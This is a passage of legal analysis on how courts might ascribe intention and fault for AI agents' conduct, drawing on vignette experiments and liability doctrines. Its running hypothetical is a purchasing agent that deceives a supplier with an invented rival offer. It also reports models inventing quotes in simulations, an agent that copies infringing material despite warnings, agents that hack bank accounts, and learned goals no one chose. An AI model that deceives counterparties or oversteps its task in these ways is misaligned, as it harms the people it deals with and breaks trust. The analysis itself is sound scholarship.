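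The outcome changes sharply at this threshold, and the data may not show which side of it a system is on. A system with a true rate of 85 instead of 100 would have to read roughly 850,000 scans before the gap between 85 and 83 reached two standard deviations, even if the 83 figure were exactly right.

Diamantis's standard encourages companies to release systems that make people safer overall. But once total errors are low enough, the supplier has little legal reason to fix the problem with the markers. A patient whose clean break was missed also has a good complaint, since any radiologist would have caught it. Paying for ten errors in 10,000 scans should not make a system with half the usual error rate uneconomic.

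Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise argue that a better overall record than human drivers is not enough. They describe a robotaxi that tracked the front half of a long articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. They also concede that people make every type of mistake they list, which is a reason not to call an error inhuman too quickly. The overall record is better suited to a regulator deciding whether to allow a system on the market, and comparison with a radiologist to the claim of one injured patient.

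### Applying a standard to a machine

Jurors know roughly how long it takes to brake, but few know whether a language model should have noticed that a price list was two years old. They may also react differently to a machine's mistake than to a person's. Abbott replies that computers are easier to judge than people, because an expert can run the same system under the same conditions and see what it does.

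That works well for stopping distances, but a language model's results can vary when it repeats the same task. If a comparable system avoids an error in 70 runs out of 100, the court still has to decide whether 70 is enough to call the error unreasonable. Yao avoids the problem by having courts check for safeguards, which an expert can verify from the code, the records and the user interface. However, a safeguard can exist without doing much good, and Yao acknowledges that users may get so used to confirmation requests that they ignore them.

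New releases cause a different difficulty, because a system that is among the best one day can fall behind the next, when a rival brings out a better model. The obvious answer is to judge a system by what was available when it acted. Abbott's conditions for holding people to a computer's standard would help. The standard would not apply if no suitable system existed, the defendant could not get one, it cost too much, or there was some other overriding reason not to use it. A hospital could fairly add that it needs time to test a new system before relying on it.

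The choice of benchmark also affects how suddenly the standard changes. If the benchmark is the best available system, the standard can jump on the day a better system is released. Diamantis's combined rate changes only as people adopt the new system, which gives suppliers and hospitals time to adjust.

### Careless conduct and intention

None of this shows that an agent intended anything. The X-ray system falls far below a radiologist's standard when it misses a clean break, but nobody would say it missed the break on purpose. Abbott's test concerns the harmful act, not a guilty mind, and he says that what a computer was "thinking" makes no difference to an accident victim. Rane leaves open what intent would mean for a model, and whether a court should examine the model's state of mind or that of the person who delegated the decision to it.

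Still, the reasonable person has roles other than setting a standard of care, and a court can use them to ascribe an intention. The observer decides what an agent's words or conduct would be taken to mean, and the best comparator for that role is a reasonable person in the recipient's position. Rane discusses *Leonard v. Pepsico*, in which a teenager claimed that a television commercial had offered him a Harrier jet for reward points. The court held that no reasonable person would have taken the commercial seriously. Rane suspects that many AI models might take it seriously, which is a good reason not to use one as the observer.

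The forecaster is harder to choose. An AI system may predict results that no person would, which could help show what its developer should have foreseen. But if courts also presume that an agent intends whatever is foreseeable, a better forecaster makes more results count as intentional. Suppose an AI purchasing agent honestly asks a small supplier for a discount, and a very capable AI system could have predicted that the supplier would have to lay off two workers. The agent would count as having intended the layoffs, although a human buyer making the same request would not. A skilled human with the information the agent had is a safer forecaster for ascribing intention.

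The care a human professional would take is a sensible minimum standard for each piece of work an AI agent does. When the question is whether a company should have prevented the harm, the better comparison is with a reasonable developer or deployer. Other AI systems can show what was technically possible, but their performance should not lower the human minimum.

The purchasing agent's false email shows why. A reasonable professional buyer cites only real offers, so the agent falls short of that standard. But AI models from a leading developer invented competing quotes in Andon Labs' simulations. If such behaviour were common, a court that compared the agent with similar systems might find nothing unreasonable about it. A court that judged the agent on its combined record could also excuse the email if the agent misled suppliers less often than human buyers do. No court would accept that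 defence from a human buyer, because a single deliberate lie is fraud even after years of honest dealing.

Under Yao's standard, the supplier could instead bring a negligence claim against whoever failed to make the agent check the sources of its factual claims, one of the controls Yao suggests.

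## How people judge an AI agent's intentions in experiments

Judges and jurors apply reasonable-person tests, so the outcome of a case may depend on how ordinary people interpret a machine's conduct. Psychologists and philosophers usually study this with vignettes, which are short invented stories that participants answer questions about. Early experiments mostly concerned robots, but two from 2026 involve AI systems more like those now in use.

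### Robots with guilty minds

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States one of twelve versions each of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either many local people fell ill, or rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did.

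People rated the act about equally wrong whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and ascribed similar levels of knowledge to all three. They blamed the robot somewhat less, but whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was human. Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. People did not prefer these for the robot, which suggests they were not using "knew" as a metaphor.

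However, the story stated whether Jarvis knew, so participants were partly repeating what they had read. The experiment shows that people will accept that a machine knows something and will blame it accordingly, but not that they can work out from emails and search records whether it knew.

The story left open whether Jarvis wanted the pollution. People were more inclined to think so when Jarvis knew about it, but the average answer stayed below the midpoint of the scale for all three versions of Jarvis. In law, intending a result covers more than wanting it, but these answers give little support to the idea that ordinary people equate foreseeing harm with aiming at it.

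Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021) is closer to the purchasing agent's case. As Stuart and Kneer summarise it, people were as willing to ascribe lying and deceptive intentions to robots as to humans, and blamed both about equally. So jurors who accepted that the purchasing agent knew there was no rival offer would probably call its email a lie.

### Judging by intention or by outcome

*How Humans Judge Machines*, a 2021 book by César Hidalgo and co-authors, compares Americans' reactions to human and machine actions. It concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that this conclusion is based on over 80 randomised experiments.

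According to Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, people judge a human more harshly as the product of harm and perceived intention rises. For a machine, harm alone explains almost all of the judgement. Suppose harm and intention are each rated from 0 to 10. A human accident with harm of 8 and intention of 1 scores 8, while a deliberate act with the same harm and intention of 9 scores 72. People would judge a machine about equally harshly in both cases. In City Journal's interview *man judging machine*, Hidalgo adds that people see less intention in machines but do not fully excuse their accidents.

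Jurors who looked mainly at the supplier's loss might find deceit even if a company's purchasing agent had only misread an old price list.

Stuart and Kneer's results do not fit this pattern well. What the robot knew strongly affected how much participants blamed it, and they blamed it slightly less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people look for a human who can answer for it. The drop in blame is small and needs replicating.

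The two sets of results may differ because participants read different information. People who read that a robot knew of a danger took this into account. Hidalgo's participants rated the machine's intention themselves. They saw little intention and may have judged the machine by the harm instead. If so, jurors will tell a machine's lies from its mistakes only when they have clear evidence of what it knew.

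### Harmful side effects

In *Side Effect* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme for profit and does not care how it affects the environment. Of those who read that the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. Of those who read that it helped the environment, 77 per cent said he had not helped it intentionally. Researchers call this difference the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect.

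Knobe had only 78 participants, but Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found the same effect. The harm was intentional according to 90.5 per cent of respondents, and 92.5 per cent said the help was unintentional. The size of the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether the respondent was a manager, so the make-up of a jury could matter.

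Under the formal definitions of intention based on causal models, the help and the harm are both unintended side effects, because the chairman would have approved the programme for the profit alone. Ordinary observers also consider the help unintended, but they call the harm intentional. Because lawsuits are about harm, a court that asks what an observer would call intentional will find intention more often than one that uses a formal definition.

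The evidence is mixed on whether people do the same with machines. *You Did That on Purpose!* compared a human, an android and a less human-like robot, and found the effect only for the human and the android. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments. When the stories described a robot in mental terms, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but did not rate the bad ones as more intentional. For a human, both ratings were higher when the consequences were bad.

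The researchers then removed the mental terms and clarified the question about responsibility. The pattern reversed, and people saw more intention in good consequences than in bad ones, for both robots and humans. Because the researchers made both changes at once, removing the mental terms may not explain the whole reversal. Still, O'Reilly (2025) concludes in *Robots as Moral Agents* that how someone describes a machine's behaviour could influence how much intent people see in it.

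Lawyers could easily exploit this. The supplier's lawyer would say that the purchasing agent decided to trick the supplier, while the manufacturer's lawyer would say of the same email that the software generated a message containing a price found nowhere in its files. Asking a language model to play the reasonable observer would not avoid such biases, since *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that fine-tuning strengthened the Knobe effect in every model tested.

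### Human-like design

Human-like design probably increases the intention and blame people ascribe to a machine, though not in every setting. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an earlier experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. In another, people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy did not directly contribute to the task. Stuart and Kneer cite their own *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), in which people ascribed more mental states and blame to AI systems they considered more cognitively sophisticated.

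By contrast, in an experiment by Malle and colleagues that Stuart and Kneer describe, people judged agents that had to choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for refusing, but put more blame on robots that were less human-like.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in disputes involving generative AI, and later asked how much mind they saw in the AI systems they use every day. The answers barely predicted how much fault they had given the AI system, with correlations of 0.12 for mental abilities such as planning and 0.11 for feelings such as pain. These correlations only compare jurors with one another, so a design change such as a human name or a friendly voice might still change what the same juror thinks.

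A company could therefore affect a verdict by changing how its agent presents itself, even if the agent's conduct stays the same. Inducing reliance already counts towards intention under Gervais and Nay's factors, so a friendly manner could count against the company twice.

### Who gets the blame

Since nobody can sue the agent, the important question for a victim is whether people who blame the machine excuse the company. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot, either a human or an autonomous AI system, instead bombs surrendering soldiers.

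People held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, although its average rating was above the midpoint in the United States and Germany. They held the general more responsible for sending an AI pilot than for sending a human, but still less responsible than a human pilot who had dropped the bomb. The average rating for the pilot and the general together did not differ significantly between the AI and human cases. People had shifted some of the responsibility to the person who deployed the system and left some with the machine. The pattern was similar in all three countries.

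In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used stories about an AI agent that hacks into bank accounts. About 160 people in Britain and the United States rated the agent and its user separately on scales from 0 to 100.

| What the user asked for | Blame on the agent | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
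| Money, with the method left to the agent | 74 | 50 |
| Neither, as the agent chose both the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

The agent carried out the hack in every version, but people rated its ability to foresee the losses higher when the user asked only for money and the agent chose to hack (69) than when the user ordered the hack (52). They gave more blame to a human who chose to hack after an AI system asked for money (94) than to the agent for the same choice (74).

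Carro and Lagnado then added a developer to the story, which lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the agent. In one version, the developer knew from its tests that the agent could attack banks and released it anyway. In another, the developer never ran the tests. People judged the developer much the same in both versions, though the comparison is imperfect because the user ordered the hack only in the first. The law might call the first developer reckless and the second only negligent, so jurors may need help with that distinction.

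Dividing the software into parts also reduced blame on the user. When the story described a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out, blame on a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28. A company might likewise be blamed less if it presents its agent to a jury as a collection of components.

In these ratings, people could blame everyone heavily at once. Nguyen and colleagues used a format closer to a verdict form, in which the shares of fault had to add up to 100 per cent. Each participant judged two of four stories about unintentional harm, such as a voice-cloning scam and an AI system that deleted business files. Of the 190 people whose answers passed a check in both stories, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one story.

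Nguyen and colleagues then told all participants that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In a case about an author's leaked manuscript, three participants had first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. Each dealt with the AI system's 15 per cent differently. The last column shows what the deployer would owe on a 100,000 dollar loss if each defendant paid only for its own share.

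| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer takes the AI system's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | 55,000 dollars |
| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | 47,000 dollars |
| The victim and the user take more than the AI system's share | 25% | 30% | 45% | 30,000 dollars |

In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI system, at least part of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. In 27 per cent, the victim's or the user's share rose more than proportionally. The experiment had no group that answered twice without the new information, so some of this shift may be people simply changing their minds. The stories were also about carelessness rather than deceit. Even so, blaming the AI system can clearly reduce what the company pays when a jury has to divide a fixed total.

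### What instructions and experts could correct

Telling jurors that an AI system is not a legal person therefore isn't enough. If the law makes a deployer responsible for its agent, the judge should also tell jurors to add the agent's share of the fault to the deployer's. Nguyen and colleagues propose a different remedy, letting the victim recover the full award from any careless deployer or user. In the last row of the table, the deployer could have to pay 75,000 dollars instead of 30,000. But the victim would still lose 25,000 dollars for his own share of the fault, so the remedy doesn't help when jurors shift blame to the victim.

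Explaining such rules to jurors seems fairly safe. Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants rules under which a small change in fault could decide whether the victim was paid or how much one defendant owed. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold afterwards, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not been taught the rules. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for the victim to be compensated, and gave the same reasons as before.

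Jurors' first impressions of what a machine intended may be harder to control than their later judgments. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, found that people processed mental descriptions of a robot's actions faster than mechanical ones. This difference grew when they had to choose between the two while mentally busy. Mental load had no effect at a later stage, which suggests that people can control the tendency once they have time to think. A judge could explain early in a trial, before jurors settle on an interpretation, that behaviour that looks purposeful may have other causes.

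Experts could help by describing an agent's actions in neutral language and showing what information it had. They cannot remove every mental term, because if the agent's written reasoning includes a plan to mislead the supplier, the jury should still see it.

In the purchasing agent's case, the judge could ask the jury to decide first whether the email claimed that a real offer existed, and then whether the agent had any information suggesting one. The jurors would consider the supplier's 40,000 dollar loss, and who should pay for it, only after answering both questions. This order would require jurors who judge machines by outcomes to consider the old price list before the loss.

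## Tracing an agent's purpose to the choices of its makers

Even if a jury finds that the purchasing agent had no information about a rival offer, the agent cannot pay the supplier. Mukherjee and Chang therefore treat an agent's apparent intention as evidence about people, a method they call Operational Agency. They look at how people designed, trained and instructed the agent, whereas Gervais and Nay look mainly at how it behaves.

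The method relies on a legal fiction, something the law treats as true because it is useful. Mukherjee and Chang call the legal personality of companies an opaque fiction, because it puts a separate defendant between victims and the people behind the company. If AI agents became legal persons, their makers could tell victims to sue an agent with no money. Operational Agency is meant to be a permeable fiction, in which a court treats the agent as if it had intentions only to examine the human choices behind it. Roman law did something similar with slaves, who were not legal persons. A master who gave a slave a fund to trade with was liable for the slave's deals up to the value of the fund, and in full for deals he had ordered.

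### Three kinds of design evidence

An agent's goal-directedness serves as a proxy for intent. The evidence includes the reward function, which scores a model's behaviour during training, and the fine-tuning data, the examples used to train an existing model further. Mukherjee and Chang say that a reward function designed to get round copyright protection would be direct evidence of specific intent. A goal such as maximising user engagement regardless of the consequences might show only recklessness or negligence.

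In the copyright example, a court hardly needs the fiction that the system has intentions. An engineer who rewards a system for defeating copyright protection presumably wants it to do so, and the court can infer that from the design documents.

Predictive processing, the agent's ability to model likely outcomes, substitutes for foresight. Evidence of it includes risk scores, logged warnings and the "embedded knowledge" that a model picks up from its training data. Mukherjee and Chang compare a developer to a drug company, which cannot call a side effect unforeseeable if its own clinical data predicted it. They would attribute constructive knowledge to the developer, meaning that the law would treat the developer as having known what it should have known.

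Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence but not for recklessness. A manager who read a warning and ignored it may have been reckless, but if nobody read the warning in the log, the company was at most negligent. Mukherjee and Chang present their method as a way to establish every level of fault, so a court using it would still have to determine who had read which warnings.

Safety architecture stands in for care. It covers content filters, human approval, limits on creating further agents, and tests in which people try to make the system misbehave. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if

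*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a deployer's software flags 2,000 purchasing emails as possibly false, and 80 of them are. Each flagged email then has a 4 per cent chance of being false. If a false one costs the supplier 40,000 dollars, the expected loss is 1,600 dollars per flagged email, while having an employee check it might cost 5 dollars. It would be careless not to check, even though 96 per cent of the warnings are false alarms and nobody knows that any particular email is false.

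Rival products can also show that a precaution was feasible. In October 2023 a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi's software misclassified the impact and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Mukherjee and Chang cite a Waymo guide from the same month, which described Waymo's cars braking to a full stop. They also rely on Cruise's later safety recall, which is weaker evidence of foresight because the company issued it after learning from the accident.

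### CreatorBot and its ScraperBots

Mukherjee and Chang draw an Operational Agency Graph to divide fault among several parties. Its nodes are people, organisations and AI agents, and its arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a description and a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light. The graph includes AI agents only so that a court can trace human influence through them.

In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a market-trends report, and CreatorBot creates other agents, called ScraperBots, which carry out mass copying. Suppose the evidence shows that the developer rewarded CreatorBot mainly for gathering data quickly and gave legal compliance a lower priority. Suppose it also shows that the developer's testers repeatedly found that the system treated infringing copying as the most efficient method, and that CreatorBot carried on after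 warnings of probable infringement appeared in its logs. Finally, suppose the only filter was a list of known pirate sites, and CreatorBot could create ScraperBots without telling the user. On these facts, Mukherjee and Chang weigh the developer's responsibility heavily, as negligence or even recklessness.

The user's arrow is light because he made an ordinary request and the design kept him from seeing what followed. It would be heavy if he had told CreatorBot to bypass the access restrictions on a named competitor's research portal. The arrow from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots shows, without assigning fault, that the copying was the very risk the developer had created. The developer therefore cannot argue that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation.

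Mukherjee and Chang leave the weights to the judge or jury, and suggest that one internal email about a risk might justify a moderate weight and a pattern of ignored warnings a heavy one. The weights do not translate into shares of the damages. Each weight also combines all three kinds of evidence, so a developer that wanted its system to infringe and one that merely installed a terrible filter could both get a heavy weight, although only the first intended any copying.

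In copyright law, that difference can now decide a case. On 25 March 2026, three weeks after the date on Mukherjee and Chang's draft, the US Supreme Court ruled that the internet provider Cox was not liable for its customers' file-sharing. Mann explains in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that people will use the service to infringe is not enough. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected the older test, under which a provider was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

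The warnings in CreatorBot's logs are evidence of knowledge, and a research tool has many lawful uses. The developer could therefore escape this form of liability even though its choices strongly influenced the agent. But *Cox* was about copying by customers, and a court might take a stricter view of a developer whose own software chose to copy.

### Dividing fault over hiring software

One of Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies is *Mobley v. Workday*, an ongoing lawsuit over software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley and others claim that Workday's tools put applicants at a disadvantage because of race, age or disability. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its tools allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

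In the graph, one arrow runs from Workday to the screening tool. Mukherjee and Chang describe the tool's goal as ranking candidates by their similarity to people who had succeeded before, a goal that can reproduce past discrimination. They argue that Workday could foresee this because federal regulators had published warnings about hiring algorithms in 2022 and 2023. They also cite a brief the federal employment regulator filed in the lawsuit in April 2024, which could not have warned Workday about anything it did before the lawsuit began. Another arrow runs from each employer to the tool, weighted by how carefully the employer checked the tool before using it.

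A later ruling fits this division. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that in June 2026 the judge refused to make Workday's liability under California's employment law depend on its customers' liability. A vendor in Workday's position is directly liable for its part in the screening.

However, the case is a poor test of whether an agent's goal can stand in for human intent. Mobley's claims concern the software's effects, and, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out, motive is irrelevant to such claims. The graph helps to decide which company did what, but Mobley does not have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate.

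### When the agent learns a different goal

Mukherjee and Chang call an agent's goal the "encoded, operational will of its human creators". This is accurate for a program that follows a fixed formula, but training can produce a goal that nobody chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to go there instead of learning to collect the coin.

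A reward function is better evidence of what the developer wanted than of what the agent was trying to do. Inferring the developer's intent from the agent's goal is also risky, because an agent may have a harmful goal that no one chose.

The problem remains even with good training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn either to report the truth or to predict what a human engineer would say. Both strategies score perfectly until the agent meets code designed to fool engineers. Similarly, a developer could reward a purchasing agent for accurate emails, but if the graders cannot check rival offers, the agent may learn only to sound accurate.

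A developer's choice of training method may be better evidence of care than the reward function is of intent. Suppose an agent is trained to reach a coin, which is in its usual place in all but one of 100 training levels. An agent that always goes to the usual place still gets 99 per cent of the possible reward, so a method that maximises average reward hardly corrects it. A method that minimises the worst shortfall would penalise the agent heavily, because it fails completely in the remaining level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that such methods were more robust than a standard one in simple grid worlds. A plaintiff would still have to show that such a method was practical for a large language model.

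Mukherjee and Chang accept that some behaviour may not be traceable to any design choice. They say that their method is not strict liability, and that nobody is at fault for behaviour that a reasonable developer could not have predicted and that no flawed safeguard made possible. A victim of such behaviour recovers nothing under their method. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), they had favoured strict or no-fault schemes for torts because they thought the causes were too hard to trace. They now say that design evidence makes questions of fault manageable again, but the moved coin shows that some behaviour may be untraceable even with complete design records.

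### What the model could have predicted

The argument from embedded knowledge also needs a limit, because a developer can have training data without knowing everything in it. A large language model's training data may describe almost every known harm, including fraud, poisoning and arson. If the developer counts as knowing all of this, almost every harm is foreseeable.

Mukherjee and Chang concede that courts would have to work out how far this kind of knowledge extends. They rely on a rule of US product law that charges sellers with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal. That rule supports the narrower and more persuasive claim that a developer can easily ask its own model what might go wrong with a product, and that a careful one would probably do so before release.

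Hindsight can bias this test. If an expert asks a model after the lawsuit begins whether a purchasing agent might invent a rival's offer, the model will very likely say yes. It would be fairer to ask the version that existed before the agent's release 100 times for the main risks of a purchasing agent, and count how many of the lists include invented offers. If 60 do, the developer should have thought of the risk, but the developer is much harder to blame if only one does.

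Mukherjee and Chang would also raise the duty to monitor and act on predictions as systems get better at making them. That higher duty is reasonable for warnings a system actually gave, but if it covered everything a powerful model could have predicted, it would come close to the strict liability they reject.

### Why a firm might keep fewer records

A firm that expects its risk logs to appear in court has a reason to record fewer warnings. It can also put its lawyers in charge of testing. Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* describes a May 2026 ruling that Workday did not have to disclose its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by stating in a public fact sheet that it tested for bias. Maatman and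 colleagues advise other companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction.

This is a serious problem for a method that depends on internal evidence. The judge did order Workday to give the applicants its own equal-employment records. Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring, so the records were relevant to what it knew about possible disparities.

Mukherjee and Chang reply that good records protect careful developers, since a firm that can document thorough testing and strong safeguards has a defence in court and may pay less for insurance. But a firm must decide whether to keep records before it knows whether they will help or hurt it, and the firms with the worst systems have the most to gain from keeping none. Mukherjee and Chang also want legislatures to require records for high-risk systems, which is a better answer. Employment law already has rules of this kind. CDF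 Labor Law warns that if an employer fails to keep data on adverse impact, meaning worse results for a protected group, a plaintiff or enforcement agency may be allowed to infer that impact from the missing data.

### The people behind the purchasing agent

Mukherjee and Chang include fine-tuners among the parties who may be at fault, but do not work through a case with one. Suppose the deployer of the purchasing agent had hired a consultancy to fine-tune it on transcripts of past negotiations, and the supplier's lawyers obtained everyone's records.

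| Party | What the records show | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It rewarded the model for winning simulated negotiations and never checked whether its claims were true | Negligence |
| Fine-tuner | It chose transcripts in which buyers won discounts by inventing rival offers, because it wanted the agent to do the same | Intent to deceive suppliers |
| Deployer | A manager read test reports of invented offers and released the agent without a check | Recklessness |
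| User | An employee told the agent to cut costs | Probably none |

Small changes in the evidence would change these results. If the consultancy had bought the transcripts in bulk and never read them, it would have been negligent at most. The deployer would also have been negligent at most if the test reports had never reached anyone. The agent would have sent the same email in each case, so its conduct alone cannot establish which of these people was dishonest.

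If the records show only carelessness, the supplier may have a negligence claim but has not proved deceit. The facts in the table are much better for the supplier, because the consultancy wanted suppliers to believe false statements and the manager apparently did not care whether the agent's statements were true. But neither of them wrote to the supplier, so to win a deceit claim it would still need a rule that counts the agent's email as a statement by one of their companies.

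## Charging the ascribed intention to a developer, deployer or user

The law has several ways to hold one party responsible for what another did or thought. Courts and legislatures developed them for employees, accomplices and companies, and each has its own requirements. The table compares five that the supplier might try after the purchasing agent's false email.

| Route | What it requires | What it transfers | The false email |
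|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | A wrong by an employee, or someone in a similar position, in the course of the work | Liability for the whole wrong | Fails unless software can commit a wrong |
| Corporate attribution | An employee who acts within the job and has the required state of mind | The act and the state of mind | Fails because no employee knew of the lie |
| Collective knowledge | Employees who each know part of the facts | Knowledge | Fails because nobody knew what the email contained |
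| Innocent agent | A person with the required state of mind who acts through someone without it | The act | Works only against someone who wanted the agent to lie |
| Careless selection or supervision | Carelessness by the principal itself | Nothing | Can support a negligence claim, but not deceit |

### Vicarious liability and the missing wrongdoer

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. American lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". If a human buyer at the manufacturer had knowingly invented the rival offer, the supplier could sue the manufacturer for the buyer's deceit without showing that any manager knew.

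The rule is attractive for AI because it does not depend on fault by the company, but it still requires a wrongful act by someone. The human buyer's intention matters because it turns a false statement into deceit, for which the employer is then liable. Even if a court accepted that the AI purchasing agent intended to deceive the supplier, the agent would have committed no wrong, because deceit is a breach of a duty that one person owes another, and software owes no duties. The rule would therefore not make the manufacturer liable. A comment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which gives them the same legal status as any other tool.

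An employer can be liable even if the injured person cannot sue the employee. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), New York's highest court let a woman sue her husband's employer for an injury he had carelessly caused her at work, although wives could not then sue their husbands. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the husband's immunity protected him from the lawsuit but did not make his carelessness lawful. The supplier could argue that the manufacturer should likewise pay for an agent that nobody can sue. However, the husband had breached a duty of care, so the comparison works only if the law recognises that an AI agent can breach a duty too.

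### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, considered this problem in its July 2026 Legal Statement on AI harms. The statement does not bind the courts, but judges are likely to consult it because few AI liability cases have reached them.

The Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable for the harm (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* treats this like any other case of employee negligence. For example, the manufacturer's employee might have been careless if the deployer had warned him that the agent invents offers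 and he never checked its emails.

The statement covers only harm that nobody set out to cause, and the published summaries of it do not discuss ascribed intentions. The reasoning about vicarious liability still applies to such intentions, because treating software as having an intention does not make it a legal person.

The final version adds an exception of sorts for "non-delegable" duties, which remain with the party that owes them even if another party or an AI does the work. The Taskforce's example is a hospital trust that uses another company's AI diagnostic tool. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The lack of another wrongdoer is less of a problem here because the trust has breached its own duty.

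These duties are rare. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), as making a party liable when a contractor negligently performs part of that party's functions. If the developer of the diagnostic tool had been careful as well, there would be no negligent contractor, and a court would have to decide whether a fault in the tool was enough for liability. A manufacturer bargaining with a supplier is unlikely to owe such a duty.

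The Taskforce's treatment of causation is more helpful to victims. Normally, someone else's free and deliberate choice can break the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm. But according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that this view draws on an analogy with children, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain even when they act deliberately.

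Suppose a man leaves a loaded gun where a child can reach it, and the child shoots someone on purpose. The man is liable for his own carelessness even though the child chose to shoot, but the child's intention does not become his. The analogy therefore helps the supplier with a negligence claim against the deployer. For deceit, the Taskforce still requires a developer or user who intended the false output or was reckless about its truth.

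### What a company knows through its staff

Companies are legal persons without minds, so the law already has rules for deciding what they know and intend. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), railway managers paid illegal rebates to companies shipping sugar. The railway argued that a corporation could not commit a crime and that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that corporations could be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents" acting within their authority.

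This rule goes further than vicarious liability because it treats the company itself as having done the act and had the state of mind. English criminal law has traditionally been narrower, attributing to a company only the state of mind of people senior enough to direct it. A 2023 statute extended this to senior managers for economic crimes. Under either approach, if nobody at the manufacturer knew about the lie, there is no knowledge to attribute.

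*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) allows a court to treat a company as knowing what its employees know between them. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than the limit, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not benefit from doing so.

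The doctrine could sometimes help the supplier. Suppose one employee at the manufacturer had read the agent's email about a rival's offer but did not know whether the offer was real, and another knew that the rival had made no offer but had not seen the email. Neither employee knew that the email was false, but a court that added their knowledge together could find that the manufacturer knew.

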